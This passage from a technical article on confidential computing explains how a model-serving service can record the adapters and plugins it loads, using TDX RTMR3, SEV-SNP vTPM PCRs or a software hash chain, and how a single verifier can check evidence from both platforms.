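Saving heads outside the VM reduces the difference, because an intruder can then rewrite only the records made since the last saved head. If an independent verifier had received the head 55 before C took control, it would later detect that the head 41, with a log of one adapter, doesn't continue from 55. The loader could also wait for the verifier to confirm each new head before loading the artifact, as it could do to keep its record across restarts. This would protect C's record about as well as a register does, but it would add a network round trip to each load and stop new loads whenever the verifier was offline.

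The difference matters most for services that load code after boot, because a plugin can attack the agent that has just recorded it. It also matters when investigators need to know what a machine loaded before an attack, or when clients connect rarely and nobody else saves the heads.

Report data is probably enough for a service that loads only safetensors adapters, keeps all its plugins in the boot image and gives nobody a root login. A client that only wants to know which adapter produced an answer doesn't need a history. In both cases the client must trust the measured software to behave correctly, but it already trusts that software to hash the right bytes. If the operator can log in as root, a software chain gives little assurance, because the client distrusts the operator, who can rewrite the chain at any time.

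### One verifier for TDX and SEV-SNP

A company that rents both kinds of machine will want one verifier and one adapter policy. The load records can be identical, byte for byte. The evidence around them comes from different places:

| What the verifier needs | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| The boot software | MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 | Launch measurement, with vTPM PCRs for later boot stages |
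| The hash of a permitted list | MRCONFIGID, 48 bytes | HOST_DATA, 32 bytes |
| The load history | RTMR3 | A PCR in a VMPL0 vTPM, or a software chain |
| A link to the nonce and connection | Report data, 64 bytes | Report data, 64 bytes, or the nonce in a vTPM quote |
| Signs of a restart | A random number recorded at boot | The same, with REPORT_ID as a further check |

If the vTPM has a SHA-384 bank, an unused PCR in that bank can match RTMR3 exactly. Both start as 48 zero bytes and use the same extension formula, so the same records in the same order produce the same value. The loader's command on AMD would be `tpm2_pcrextend 8:sha384=$D`, and the replay function shown earlier would work without changes. An Arm VM needs a different hash length, so its registers would hold different values for the same log.

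A SHA-384 hash of a permitted list fits in MRCONFIGID but not in HOST_DATA, so the service can use SHA-256 for both and fill the last 16 bytes of MRCONFIGID with zeros. On AMD without a vTPM, the service also has to put hashes of the kernel, its command line and its initial files in the measured initial memory. Otherwise, the launch measurement may cover little more than the firmware.

Linux gives programs one way to request a signed report on both platforms, but they need different code on each to extend a register. Reviewing Mujawar's Arm series, *[PATCH 0/3] arm64/virt*, Jason Gunthorpe asked how ordinary software was supposed to choose between the new files it adds, a TPM and another platform's equivalent. He wanted one interface that could list the available measurements, sign them with a nonce, and update the log and the register together. Suzuki Poulose, who had defended the patches,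 agreed that such an interface would help. Until Linux has one, the loader needs a small module for each platform behind a common `extend` function.

The verifier has to check Intel's and AMD's signatures separately and account for how each platform links the load history to the hardware. It should also report the kind of protection, for example `register`, `vtpm` or `software-chain`. The hospital's policy could then require a register or a protected vTPM for any service that loads plugins, and accept a software chain for one that loads only adapters. If the verifier only reported success, an operator who wanted to erase a load could send the hospital to an AMD machine with a software chain, and the hospital couldn't tell that the evidence was weaker.

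A service on TDX can extend RTMR3 with the same records it adds to the software chain. This adds almost no overhead, and each verifier can check whichever value it supports. Using only the software chain on both platforms would be more uniform, but it would lose useful protection on TDX.
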